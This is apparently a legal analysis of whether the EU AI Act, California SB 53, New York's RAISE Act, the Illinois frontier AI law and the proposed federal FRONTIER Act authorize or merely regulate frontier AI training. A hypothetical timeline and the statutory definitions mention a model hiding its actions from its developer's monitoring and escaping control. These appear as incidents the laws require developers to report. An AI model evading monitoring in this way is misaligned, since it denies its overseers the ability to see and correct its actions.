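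### The aims in Article 1 and Recital 1

The better textual evidence for authorization is in the act's opening. The European Commission's *Article 1* lists among the act's purposes improving the internal market, promoting "the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" and "supporting innovation", along with ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. A legislature that sets out to promote a technology can hardly claim to have no view on whether it should exist.

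Article 1, the act's purpose clause, shows that EU lawmakers favoured AI in general, but the act's definition of AI covers spam filters and route planners as well as the largest language models. Someone could promote the uptake of trustworthy AI and also want to ban the training of models that nobody yet knows how to make trustworthy. The clause is therefore weak evidence that lawmakers made a decision about frontier development.

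Recital 1, one of the numbered statements of reasons that come before the articles of an EU law, is more specific. As EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1689* (2024) reproduces it from the Official Journal, the recital explains that the act ensures the free movement of AI-based goods and services across borders, and thereby prevents member states from restricting the "development, marketing and use of AI systems", "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". This reverses the usual approval requirement, because member states need authorization to restrict the development of AI systems, while companies don't need it to develop them.

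This sentence refers only to AI systems, not models, and it is a recital, not an article. The Court of Justice of the EU, which has the final say on the meaning of EU law, uses recitals to interpret articles, not to contradict or replace them. If the sentence were an article and covered models, developers would have a protected permission against every member state. Many EU product laws, such as the Machinery Regulation, contain an article that forbids member states to impede the sale of products that comply. The AI Act has no such article, so a company that wants to rely on free movement has to argue from the scope of the act as a whole.

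### How harmonization can protect a permission

That argument depends on how completely the EU has harmonized the subject, meaning replaced different national rules with common ones. Minimum harmonization lets member states set stricter rules than the EU's, while full or maximum harmonization does not. If the EU fully harmonized the safety rules for toasters, for example, a member state could not require a thicker cord and would have to let shops sell any toaster that met the EU standard.

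The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius analyzed the Commission's original proposal in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). The proposal aimed to harmonize rules for all AI systems, but its duties fell almost entirely on a much smaller group, mainly high-risk systems. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called this mismatch unusual, because EU product laws of this type don't normally harmonize matters on which they impose no requirements. Under the draft, the EU would have had few or no rules for most AI systems, and member states could not have added their own.

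The draft had no rule on the carbon footprint of ordinary AI systems, but their sale would still have fallen within the field it harmonized. A member state that wanted to limit the carbon footprint of AI systems sold there would therefore have had to rely on narrow exceptions in the EU treaties and obtain the Commission's approval. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius described the result as a "cliff edge" between systems with many rules and systems with practically none.

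The state law that protected coffee carts from town bans covered only licensed sellers, but full harmonization can protect a permission even when no one has considered the product. It would bar member states from forbidding an AI system outside the high-risk list, which had previously been lawful because none of them had forbidden it.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius were less certain about national rules on the use of AI systems than about rules on their sale. They compared the draft with a tobacco directive that the Court of Justice had interpreted in *Philip Morris*. Tobacco companies argued that the directive was invalid because it let member states add stricter rules, such as plain packaging, in a field that the EU had harmonized. The Court rejected the argument. Relying on wording that limited the directive's scope, it found that the directive harmonized only certain aspects of packaging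 and left others to the member states. The draft AI Act had no comparable wording covering its whole scope, which made it harder for a member state to argue that the EU had left room for national rules.

One clause in the final text expressly lets member states go further than the act. Article 2(11), which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, allows them to keep or introduce laws "more favourable to workers" on employers' use of AI systems. The clause protects national labour law but may weaken the case for other national rules, because legislators would not have needed to reserve this one area if member states were already free to go further in any area.

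Later scholarship on the final text makes the same complaint more forcefully. On this view, the act's main effect may be to take power from member states, because it covers nearly all policy on AI systems but places substantial duties on few of them, and so would deregulate more than it regulates. Someone can hold this view and still favour common European rules, since the objection is to displacing national law without replacing it.

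Chapter V needs separate analysis because the 2021 draft had no chapter on general-purpose models, and legislators added one during the negotiations over foundation models. For AI systems, Article 1(2) harmonizes the rules on marketing them, putting them into service and using them, but for general-purpose models it harmonizes only the rules on "the placing on the market". A member state that wanted to regulate how developers train models could rely on this narrower wording, much as the Court relied on the limited wording of the tobacco directive.

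### Training, internal use and the exclusion of research

Two exclusions in the final act make it still harder to read Chapter V as a decision about training. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) is broader and excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on systems or models before they go on the market or into service, except testing in real-world conditions. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models in research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

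The early notification duty appears to conflict with these exclusions, because a company may have to notify the Commission of a model it has not yet trained, under an act that does not apply to development before release. The two can be reconciled because the duty falls on a "provider", which for models means someone who develops one, or has one developed, and places it on the market. On this reading, the act requires early notice from companies that plan to place a model on the European market, rather than supervising training for its own sake.

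The Act's rules for general-purpose models depend more on where a model is sold than on where it is trained. Article 2(1) covers providers that place these models on the EU market, wherever the providers are established. A company that trains a model in Virginia and sells it in Paris has to comply. If another company trained a larger model in Finland, which is in the EU, and sold it only in Asia, the rules on placing models on the EU market would not seem to apply.

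Internal use is harder to classify. Under the act's definitions, an AI system can be "put into service", including through supply "for own use in the Union", but a model cannot. A developer that turns its new model into a coding tool for its own engineers in Berlin has arguably put a system into service, unless the tool serves only scientific research. Recital 97 exempts some purely internal uses from the duties for models, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. On the scope test, the act clearly covers release, may cover some internal use and leaves most training out.

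Article 2(8) most naturally places development outside both the act's duties and its protection. Lawmakers can decline to regulate an activity without promising that nobody else will, and a rule that "does not apply" to an activity is poor ground for striking down a national law about it. An opponent could object that the exclusion is itself a decision to leave research free. Recital 25, as artificialintelligenceact.eu gives it, supports this reading, because it says the act should support innovation, respect freedom of science and "not undermine research and development activity". Recital 1 also mentions the development of AI systems among the things that member states may not restrict. The article's next sentence complicates matters too, because it requires such activities to comply with "applicable Union law" without mentioning national law.

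The duties in Chapter V also fail the test of whether a ban on development would contradict them. If legislators added an article forbidding anyone to train a model with more than 10^27 operations, the duties to notify, document and evaluate would still apply to smaller models, and none would contradict the new article. The ban would conflict with the spirit of Article 1, but not with any permission in the chapter.

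Under Recital 63, classifying an AI system as high-risk does not mean that its use is lawful under other EU law or under national law compatible with EU law. A hiring system can satisfy every high-risk requirement and still break employment law. People sometimes cite the recital as proof that the act authorizes nothing. It is strong evidence against treating regulation as authorization, but it concerns only high-risk systems, and the recitals on general-purpose models contain no equivalent. It also does not preserve national laws that the act displaces, because it refers only to national law compatible with EU law.

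### What Article 114 lets the EU decide

The EU may legislate only where its treaties give it power. According to EU Monitor, the AI Act relies on two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 16 concerns personal data, and Article 114 allows the Parliament and the Council to harmonize national laws so that the internal market works. Under Article 114, legislators ask whether differences between national rules obstruct trade or distort competition, which they can determine without considering whether a product ought to exist.

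The Court of Justice has set limits on this power. In 2000 it annulled a directive that banned most tobacco advertising, because the predecessor of Article 114 gave the EU no general power to regulate the market, and a measure had to actually improve how the market worked. In 2004, however, it upheld an EU ban on selling snus, a tobacco placed under the lip, in every member state except Sweden. The Court accepted that legislators may respond to obstacles to trade by requiring all member states to allow a product, attaching conditions to it or banning its sale.

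On that reasoning the EU could have kept frontier models off the European market, so the act passes the power test for release. It is less clear that it passes for training. The EU might justify a ban on training models for sale by arguing that different national bans would distort competition between developers. But it is hard to see how banning the training of a model that nobody will ever sell would improve the market. If Article 114 doesn't allow such a ban, the Parliament and the Council had no power under it to refuse this training, and so could not have used it to authorize the training.

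Even where legislators have this power, they can use it without deciding that a technology should exist. One reason for the act, given in Recital 3, is that "diverging national rules may lead to the fragmentation of the internal market". That is a reason for the EU to set the rules instead of 27 member states, and a legislator could accept it while wanting the common rules to ban the technology. In this respect, the vote on the act resembles the vote on the last version of Marlow's statute.

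Setting the rules at EU level also makes them harder for voters to change. The Parliament and the Council can amend or repeal the act, but under the treaties they can normally legislate only on a proposal from the Commission. Voters in one member state who want stricter rules on models in the harmonized field have to persuade the Commission to propose them, then win over most of the Parliament and a qualified majority of governments. They have far less control than Marlow's voters, who could change their statute at the next session.

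### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

In Chapter V, the Omnibus amended only Article 56(6), on the codes of practice that providers can follow to show how they meet their duties. Under the original text, the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act, a formal legal measure, and give it general validity in the EU. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate instead. According to Recital 41 of the Official Journal text, the codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption that a company complies. Developers have therefore lost an official approval they might have cited, although it would have covered only their methods of compliance.

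The Omnibus also added an express permission, Article 4a, which lets providers of AI systems and models process sensitive personal data, such as data about health or ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. A clause banning all such processing would contradict the article, so it passes the act test for this one step in development. When legislators wanted to permit this processing, they wrote that providers "may exceptionally process" the data and listed six conditions. They wrote nothing similar about training a model.

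Even the act's new prohibitions do not cover development. Since 2 December 2026 the act has banned certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Under Recital 12 of the Omnibus, the ban should not prevent providers from "developing the technical capabilities" to generate images or similar material, and for providers it covers only placing systems on the market or putting them into service. The original act likewise controls what companies supply and how people use it more than what developers build.

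For AI systems, the Omnibus may have widened the gap that worried Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius. It postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, while the articles defining the act's scope have applied since February 2025. If the act already displaces national rules, member states cannot fill the gap with their own rules during the delay. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, rather than national authorities, exclusive supervision of many systems whose provider built the underlying model. Neither change extends the act's harmonization to training.

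### A member state that bans training

Suppose a member state makes it a crime to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations on its territory, but does not restrict the sale or use of models trained elsewhere. A developer with a data centre there challenges the law in a national court, which asks the Court of Justice whether the AI Act permits such a law.

The developer would rely on Recital 1 and the structure of Chapter V. It would argue that EU legislators considered models with systemic risk, chose to impose safety duties rather than a ban, and set the threshold for those duties at 10^25 training operations. On this argument, a member state that bans training above that threshold is replacing the EU's choice with its own. The developer could add that a model nobody may train cannot be placed on the market, so the ban indirectly defeats the harmonized rules.

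The member state would answer that the EU harmonized only the placing of models on the market and excluded earlier development. The state's law lets every lawfully released model circulate freely, including models larger than those it bans companies from training domestically. On the text alone, the state's argument seems stronger because it relies on articles, while the developer's best support is a sentence in a recital about systems.

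Even if the member state won that point, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that companies can challenge national restrictions under the treaties' free-movement rules where EU law has not fully harmonized the subject. The member state would then have to show that its ban served a public interest and was proportionate. The developer would argue that the ban achieved little, since the developer could train the same model across the border and sell it in the member state. The member state might reply that it wanted to prevent accidents or thefts of model weights at data centres on its own soil. It is difficult to predict how a court would weigh a small chance of very great harm against a certain loss of investment.

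If the Court decided that the act did cover training, the treaty exceptions would offer little help. After harmonization, Article 114(5) allows a new national measure only if it is based on new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment and addresses a problem specific to that member state. The risk of a catastrophe caused by AI fits neither condition well. National security looks more promising, because Article 2(3) of the act leaves member states' powers over it intact. But the Court does not exempt a measure from EU law merely because a government cites security.

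A ban on selling the same models would be much weaker, because it would fall directly within the subject that Article 1(2)(e) harmonizes. A provider that had met its duties under Chapter V could argue that the member state had to admit its model, and it would have a strong claim to a protected permission. A ban on using systems built on such models would raise the problem that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius left open. It would also face the difficulty that the final Article 1 still includes the use of AI systems in the harmonized subject. No member state has enacted a ban on training above a compute threshold, so the Court has not had to decide whether developers' permission to train in the EU is protected or bare.

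## The text of the California, New York and Illinois laws and of the proposed federal FRONTIER Act

The American state laws are more explicit than the AI Act. California and Illinois expressly take certain powers away from their cities. New York and Illinois prohibit large developers from building a frontier model until they have filed a form with the state. On its face, this prohibition resembles the approval requirement in Marlow's revised statute, which did authorize training, so whether it also authorizes development depends largely on what the form contains and whether an official can reject it.

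### What the legislatures declared

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) opens with sixteen findings. The first is that California is "leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research", and the second lists benefits legislators hoped for, from medicine to wildfire prevention. If SB 53 contains a decision in favour of frontier development, these two findings are a natural place to look for it.

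New York's findings are almost the same as California's. The March 2026 amendment to the RAISE Act, bill S 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), replaced the original article with a new one. The new article begins by declaring that New York is leading the world, and it keeps California's reference to wildfires. Legislators who borrow a sentence may well agree with it, but the borrowing makes it poor evidence that they weighed anything. Illinois enacted its law without findings.

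Some of California's other findings are more relevant to whether the law authorizes development. The legislature found that advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks, including loss of control, unless companies develop them with care. It also found that legislation should track the frontier and alert policymakers and the public to serious risks, and that models from smaller companies may need additional legislation in future. Together, these findings describe a warning system but leave undecided how the legislature would respond to a warning.

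The last finding states an intent "to create more transparency" and adds that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care. This wording presupposes that companies will go on developing frontier models, but that doesn't necessarily imply approval, just as a law on rescuing sailors presupposes that ships will sink without approving of shipwrecks.

### The duties in SB 53

A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how the developer approaches ten topics, such as its capability thresholds for identifying dangerous models, its security for unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The Legislature chose the topics but left the content to the developer. No clause sets a level of risk above which a developer must not train or release a model.

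SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The definition excludes mass unemployment and harm that builds up over many small incidents. For the risks it covers, the act requires developers to plan and report, but does not make it an offence to create such a risk.

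The framework can still bind the company that writes it. Suppose a developer promises to halt training if tests show that its model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. If the tests show this and the developer keeps training, it has violated its own framework, and the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million. SB 53 therefore gives legal force to a prohibition on training, but the company wrote that prohibition and can remove it without anyone's consent. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

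A developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new frontier model. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. A company can meet this requirement by including the information in the technical document it already publishes with a model. Because the report may come out at the same time as the model, officials and the public are not guaranteed time to read it before the release. Sharing a model with outsiders mainly so they can develop or evaluate it does not count as a release.

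California's law also requires two kinds of report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates disaster response. Large developers must send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them, and must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if no one is injured, provided that the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

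SB 53's civil penalty clause covers only large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must report incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty if it fails to.

The act also supports AI development directly. It creates a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster that "advances the development and deployment" of AI that is safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable. This is better evidence of a choice to support development than the sentence about leading the world, because it commits the state to do something. But CalCompute is only loosely connected to frontier development. The section doesn't mention frontier models, and most university research uses far less computing power than the threshold. The consortium only has to deliver a plan by 1 January 2027, and only if the Legislature provides money.

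SB 53 also has a savings clause, under which the act's duties add to those under other laws, relieve nobody of any other duty and leave existing rights and remedies intact. New York and Illinois adopted the same clause almost word for word. A developer that has published every document on time can still face a lawsuit from someone its model injures, and the act does not list compliance as a defence. A developer that told customers California had cleared its model might break the act's ban on materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

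If SB 53 also banned training, the ban would not contradict any of these duties. The same is true of Marlow's original act. SB 53 covers more than that act because it requires developers to assess and report on internal use, but it does not expressly permit training.

### What cities may still do

SB 53 does, however, displace any rule that a city, county or other local agency adopted on or after 1 January 2025 if the rule deals specifically with how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. This gives developers a protected permission against California's local governments, though a narrower one than the last version of Marlow's statute gave.

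If a Californian city banned the training of frontier models because one might escape control, a developer would argue that the ban regulates frontier developers because of catastrophic risk, and would probably win. The city could reply that a ban decides whether the risk exists, while the clause covers only how developers manage it. If the city refused a permit for a data centre because the area lacks water, the clause would not apply, since water rules are not specifically about frontier developers. A ban meant to protect jobs would be harder to classify, because it would single out frontier developers, but losing jobs is not a catastrophic risk under the act.

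Illinois restricts local regulation more tightly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* makes the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State" and denies home rule on the subject. Home rule is the power that the Illinois constitution gives many cities, and Cook County, to govern their own affairs. A local ordinance on frontier models would therefore be invalid whether it was meant to protect jobs or to prevent catastrophe. The enacted wording covers only frontier models, so it does not reach a city rule on hiring software, for example, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes the clause as displacing local AI regulation.

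New York's amended act has no such clause, although a court could still decide that state law implicitly bars local rules. In California and Illinois, legislators plainly decided that certain local majorities may not restrict frontier developers. As in Marlow, either legislature could still ban frontier development without contradicting its clause on cities.

### New York's filing requirement

Section 1428 of the amended RAISE Act provides that "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in New York, even in part, unless it has filed a current disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and paid its share of the office's costs. "Develop" covers training, and "operate" appears to cover internal use. No clause in SB 53 or Chapter V of the AI Act applies to frontier development as directly.

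In the statement, the developer gives its names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts for official inquiries. It does not have to describe the model, the computing power it plans to use, its test results or its safety plans. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information materially changes. The office publishes a list of the developers that have filed.

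No provision allows the office to refuse, delay or revoke a statement because a model is dangerous. The developer ends the prohibition by filing and paying, so the law requires notice, not approval. It is as if the council with the hygiene bylaw also required cart sellers to give their names to the town clerk and help pay for the milk inspector. A seller who did neither would be trading unlawfully, but the clerk could not decide whether the town should have carts.

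The office might try to expand what the filing requires. It prescribes the form of the statement, which must contain all the information the office requires, and it may make regulations to implement the act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the office's rulemaking and enforcement authority broad. The rulemaking section also lets the office consider further reporting requirements, including the transmission of safety frameworks. The office could perhaps demand a safety plan with the statement and treat a filing without one as incomplete. But a developer could meet that demand by sending the plan, and the act does not give the office the power to refuse the filing because the plan is worrying.

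The prohibition also looks like evidence on the question test. Deleting the exception for approved training from Marlow's revised statute would have left a ban, and so would deleting New York's conditions about filing and paying. Every member who voted for the amendment voted on words that forbid development in some circumstances. But Marlow's exception required an official to judge a safety plan, so members had to consider when training should go ahead. New York requires only a form and a payment, and a legislator could support that requirement just to find out which companies the state was regulating.

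Section 1428 also does not state that a developer may train once it has filed. A hospital may forbid visitors to enter a ward without washing their hands, but that rule does not entitle anyone with clean hands to enter, and the hospital can still close the ward to visitors. New York could likewise add a ban on all frontier training to its act, which would make the filing rule unnecessary but would not contradict it. In practice, most people would assume that a company on the official list may go ahead. That assumption is reasonable because no other New York law forbids the training, but the absence of a ban does not show that New York decided to permit it.

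The penalties are also small for a rule about whether a company may build a frontier model. After notice and a hearing, the office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day without a filing and collect the unpaid costs. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the smallest large developer's revenue. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* lists a missing disclosure statement as a violation for which the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Neither penalty clause provides for an order to stop training.

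Illinois copied the filing requirement, with annual renewal, but filings go to the state's Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security instead. It also copied the drafting faults. Both laws penalize a person who develops or operates a "large frontier model" without filing, but neither defines that term, and both define a "large" category only for developers.

### The independent audit in Illinois

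Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, which produces an official-looking judgment that the California and New York laws do not provide. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, if that is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require that they be read on the premises and may restrict note-taking.

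The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the act on frameworks and transparency. The auditor also describes any material deviations, recommends improvements and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send that copy to the agency and the Attorney General.

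A bad audit report has no automatic consequence under the act, which does not require the developer to pause training, withdraw a model or postpone a release. Skipping the audit is a violation, but a developer that undergoes one and does badly has still complied with the audit clause. The Attorney General may still use the findings. If they show that the developer broke its own framework or made false statements about it, those are separate violations, with penalties of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one.

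A favorable audit report is just as limited, because the auditor checks whether the company met the act's requirements, not whether the model meets a standard of safety. If a developer's framework accepts a one in a thousand chance of a catastrophe, an auditor who finds that the company measured that chance correctly and followed its procedures can report full compliance, even if nobody outside the company would accept the risk.

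The audit would matter more if it protected the developer in court. Under the Illinois savings clause, the audit does not limit anyone's existing right to sue, though a company could presumably offer the report as evidence that it took care. A legislature could give audited developers a defence, or a presumption that they acted reasonably. If California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, has that effect, it adds a protection that SB 53 does not provide. Such a protection would reduce what a developer might owe the people it harms, but a state could grant it without deciding that anyone may train a frontier model.

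### One model from training to release

A hypothetical San Francisco company has revenue of $2 billion and has never trained a frontier model. On 1 March 2028 it starts training one in a data centre near Buffalo, New York. Training ends on 31 May. For the next three months its engineers in San Francisco, New York and Chicago use the model to write software, and on 1 September the company offers it to customers in all three states.

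On 10 July, during the internal use, engineers discover that the model has hidden its actions from the company's monitoring system. Nobody was testing it for such behaviour, and the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, so it is a critical safety incident in all three states.

| Date in 2028 | What a public body learns | What a public body could stop under the three laws |
|---|---|---|
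| By 1 March, training starts | New York's office receives the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts. The company publishes its safety framework. | Nothing, if the company files. If it does not, training is unlawful and the office can impose daily fines. |
| March to May, training | Nothing about this model, unless an incident occurs or an employee reports a danger | Nothing |
| By 1 June, internal use starts in Chicago | The Illinois agency receives a similar filing. | Nothing, if the company files |
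| 10 July, the model deceives its developer | New York and Illinois receive reports by 13 July, California by 25 July. | Nothing. Officials can review the reports and pass them to other agencies. |
| About 31 August | All three states receive a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. | Nothing |
| 1 September, release | Anyone can read the transparency report, perhaps for the first time that day. | Nothing. Attorneys general can later seek penalties for a missing or false report. |
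| After the first audit | Illinois receives the redacted report. | Nothing. The Attorney General can seek penalties for violations it reveals. |

Without the July incident, officials might have learned nothing specific about the model until the day before its release, because the first three-month summary would have been due only when internal use ended. In California, the company could have proposed a six-month schedule, and if that schedule was reasonable, the summary would have arrived after customers had the model. In New York and Illinois, a company can use a different schedule only if the state agency agrees.

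The California and Illinois laws also protect employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities. Such an employee could alert a state attorney general in April, long before any deadline, but the attorney general would have no power under these laws to halt the training.

Other law might supply a power to stop the model. A court can sometimes order a company to end unlawful conduct, police can act against crimes, and the savings clauses leave these powers in place. A governor could also ask legislators for an emergency statute. None of these options depends on the frontier AI laws. Under the three laws, the person best placed to stop the model is the executive who decides whether the company's framework requires it.

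### A federal power to stop development

In July 2026 a bipartisan group in Congress, led by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), proposed the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would create a public power of a kind that the state laws lack. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, with no further action by 9 September.

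According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the proposed FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the states but puts developers in tiers by revenue and AI spending. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years, would have to publish a framework, register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce and undergo an annual audit. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, would also have to retain an independent verification organization licensed by the Under Secretary.

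The verifiers would do more than Illinois's auditors. They would assess whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. To apply that standard, a verifier has to judge whether the world is better off with the model, which no state law requires anyone to do. But a private organization would make that judgment, and the summary describes no power to stop a model merely because its risks outweigh its benefits.

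The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use only if a verifier or official found a catastrophic risk to be imminent, which it defines as "present or impending". A verifier that considered a risk imminent would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final order after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Breaking an order could cost a developer $10 million per violation per day, and deliberate violations would be crimes.

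In the San Francisco company's case, federal officials would have received a report of the July incident, and the Secretary could have ordered the company to stop using the model while engineers investigated. The Secretary would have had to show that the danger was imminent and would have borne the burden of justifying the order at any hearing. A warning that the next, larger model might be dangerous would probably not be enough.

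The power to suspend development shows that the bill's drafters considered stopping development and chose to allow this only as a temporary, exceptional measure. If Congress enacted the bill after debating that choice, the case for democratic authorization would be stronger than under any of the state laws. The power does not itself permit development, though, because a legislature could combine it with a ban. According to the summary, the bill would also add some protection by making emergency orders the only way any federal actor could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Other agencies would lose whatever power they had to do so on that ground.

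### Whether the states could go further

The greater dispute is over state laws. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have suspended state laws related to AI development for three years, which had brought Trahan significant opposition. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the suspension alongside new federal duties on transparency, incidents and whistleblowers. The suspension would have come close to protecting AI development itself, though only for three years.

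The July bill covers a narrower subject, and the summary mentions no expiry date. Section 9 would prohibit states and their cities from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, auditing and independent verification, and incident reporting. It would preserve laws of general application, laws protecting minors, rules on how deployers and users employ AI, and states' rules on their own purchase and use of AI. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause is aimed at.

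The word "new" leaves some doubt about how much of those three statutes would survive. It could mean obligations that states impose after the federal act, in which case the existing laws would stay in force but legislators could not strengthen them. It could also mean any obligation that the federal act does not already contain, in which case much of the existing laws would be displaced too. The summary supports the second reading because it names the three statutes as targets. California's SB 53 would not prevent this, since by its own terms it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

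Supporters of the FRONTIER Act want one set of rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, co-sponsor Scott Peters, a California Democrat, contrasts the bill's uniform standards with a patchwork of fifty state laws. Skadden likewise describes the three existing state laws as part of an emerging patchwork. Avoiding a patchwork, like the EU's aim of avoiding divergent national rules, is a reason for one legislature to set the rules instead of many, but it does not indicate how strict those rules should be.

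Trahan's outline of 19 November 2026 would instead keep stricter state laws. This amounts to floor preemption, under which federal law sets a minimum and displaces only weaker rules. Developers would still have to comply with the federal law, but they could not use it to avoid a state's stricter requirements.

The July bill and the November outline would have different effects if New York decided in 2029 to turn its filing into an approval requirement, forbidding anyone to train a frontier model until an independent verifier had found the plan safe. Under the July bill, a developer could object that Section 9 bars states from imposing new obligations concerning independent verification. The developer would probably win and go on training. Under the November outline, New York's rule would be stricter than the federal one and would stand. The bill as introduced therefore comes closer to a protected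 permission, because it stops other public bodies from restricting developers in ways they could have before.

Even the July bill might not protect developers from an outright ban. If New York prohibited frontier training without requiring audits or reports, the state could argue that the ban falls into none of the three areas. New York might then be free to ban all frontier training but not to make it conditional on a verifier's approval. A developer would call that result absurd and argue that Congress had chosen oversight over prohibition. It could add that Section 9's list of preserved state laws includes rules on deployers and users but no bans on development. The state would reply that Congress could have expressly displaced bans but listed other things instead.

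The November approach would avoid most of this argument, but it would need a definition of "stricter". A 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident is stricter than a 15-day one, but an audit by a state agency may or may not be stricter than one by a licensed private verifier. A ban is the strictest rule if it counts as a safety rule, but a developer could argue that a minimum standard for building frontier models implies that building them is permitted.

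## The legislative record: whether any legislature was asked to refuse

None of the enacted laws bans frontier development, but their text does not show whether legislators rejected a ban or never considered one. Drafts, committee reports, amendments and roll calls are better evidence because they record the proposals put to members, including those that failed. If a chamber votes down a proposal to stop training, its members were asked to refuse development and chose not to.

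The record cannot establish a single intention behind a majority vote, because members can vote for the same safety duties and disagree about whether training should continue, as in the two imaginary chambers. A sponsor's speech shows what the sponsor thought and what other members could have heard.

### California before and after the veto

The California Legislature came closest to a refusal in 2024, when it passed SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, the state senator who later wrote SB 53. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, compares the two bills. Under SB 1047, developers would have needed safety measures in place before training began, including the ability to shut the model down. The bill would also have prohibited the release of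 a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning mass casualties or comparably severe damage. The Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a violation.

The bill as introduced went further and barred developers from training a model while an unreasonable risk of this kind remained. Amendments removed that prohibition. The final text still barred developers from using such a model, even internally, for purposes other than training, evaluation or complying with the law.

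Both chambers passed the final text by wide margins in August 2024. California's legislators were therefore asked whether companies may release a certain kind of frontier model, and most voted to forbid it. That prohibition clearly went beyond paperwork. The bill neither forbade frontier development in general nor expressly permitted it, since all of its duties were compatible with a complete ban on training.

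Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards even to a large system's basic functions. He did not defend a right to release dangerous models, and he said that safety protocols "must be adopted".

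It is difficult to count the veto as a democratic decision to let such releases go ahead, even though Newsom answers to voters and could have signed the bill. The veto left developers with the same bare permission they had before. His stated reasons are equally consistent with wanting a different restriction and wanting none. The Legislature could have overridden him with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it has not overridden any governor in more than four decades, so its failure to try is poor evidence that members had changed their minds.

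Newsom then asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. SB 53 enacted some of these recommendations. The committee's analysis describes the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" and as a "very light-touch approach". It dropped SB 1047's prohibition on dangerous releases, its requirement for a shutdown capability and its proposed state board for frontier models. Under SB 1047, a first offence that caused harm could have cost a developer up to 10% of what it spent on computing power for training, or $20 million on a $200 million training run. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

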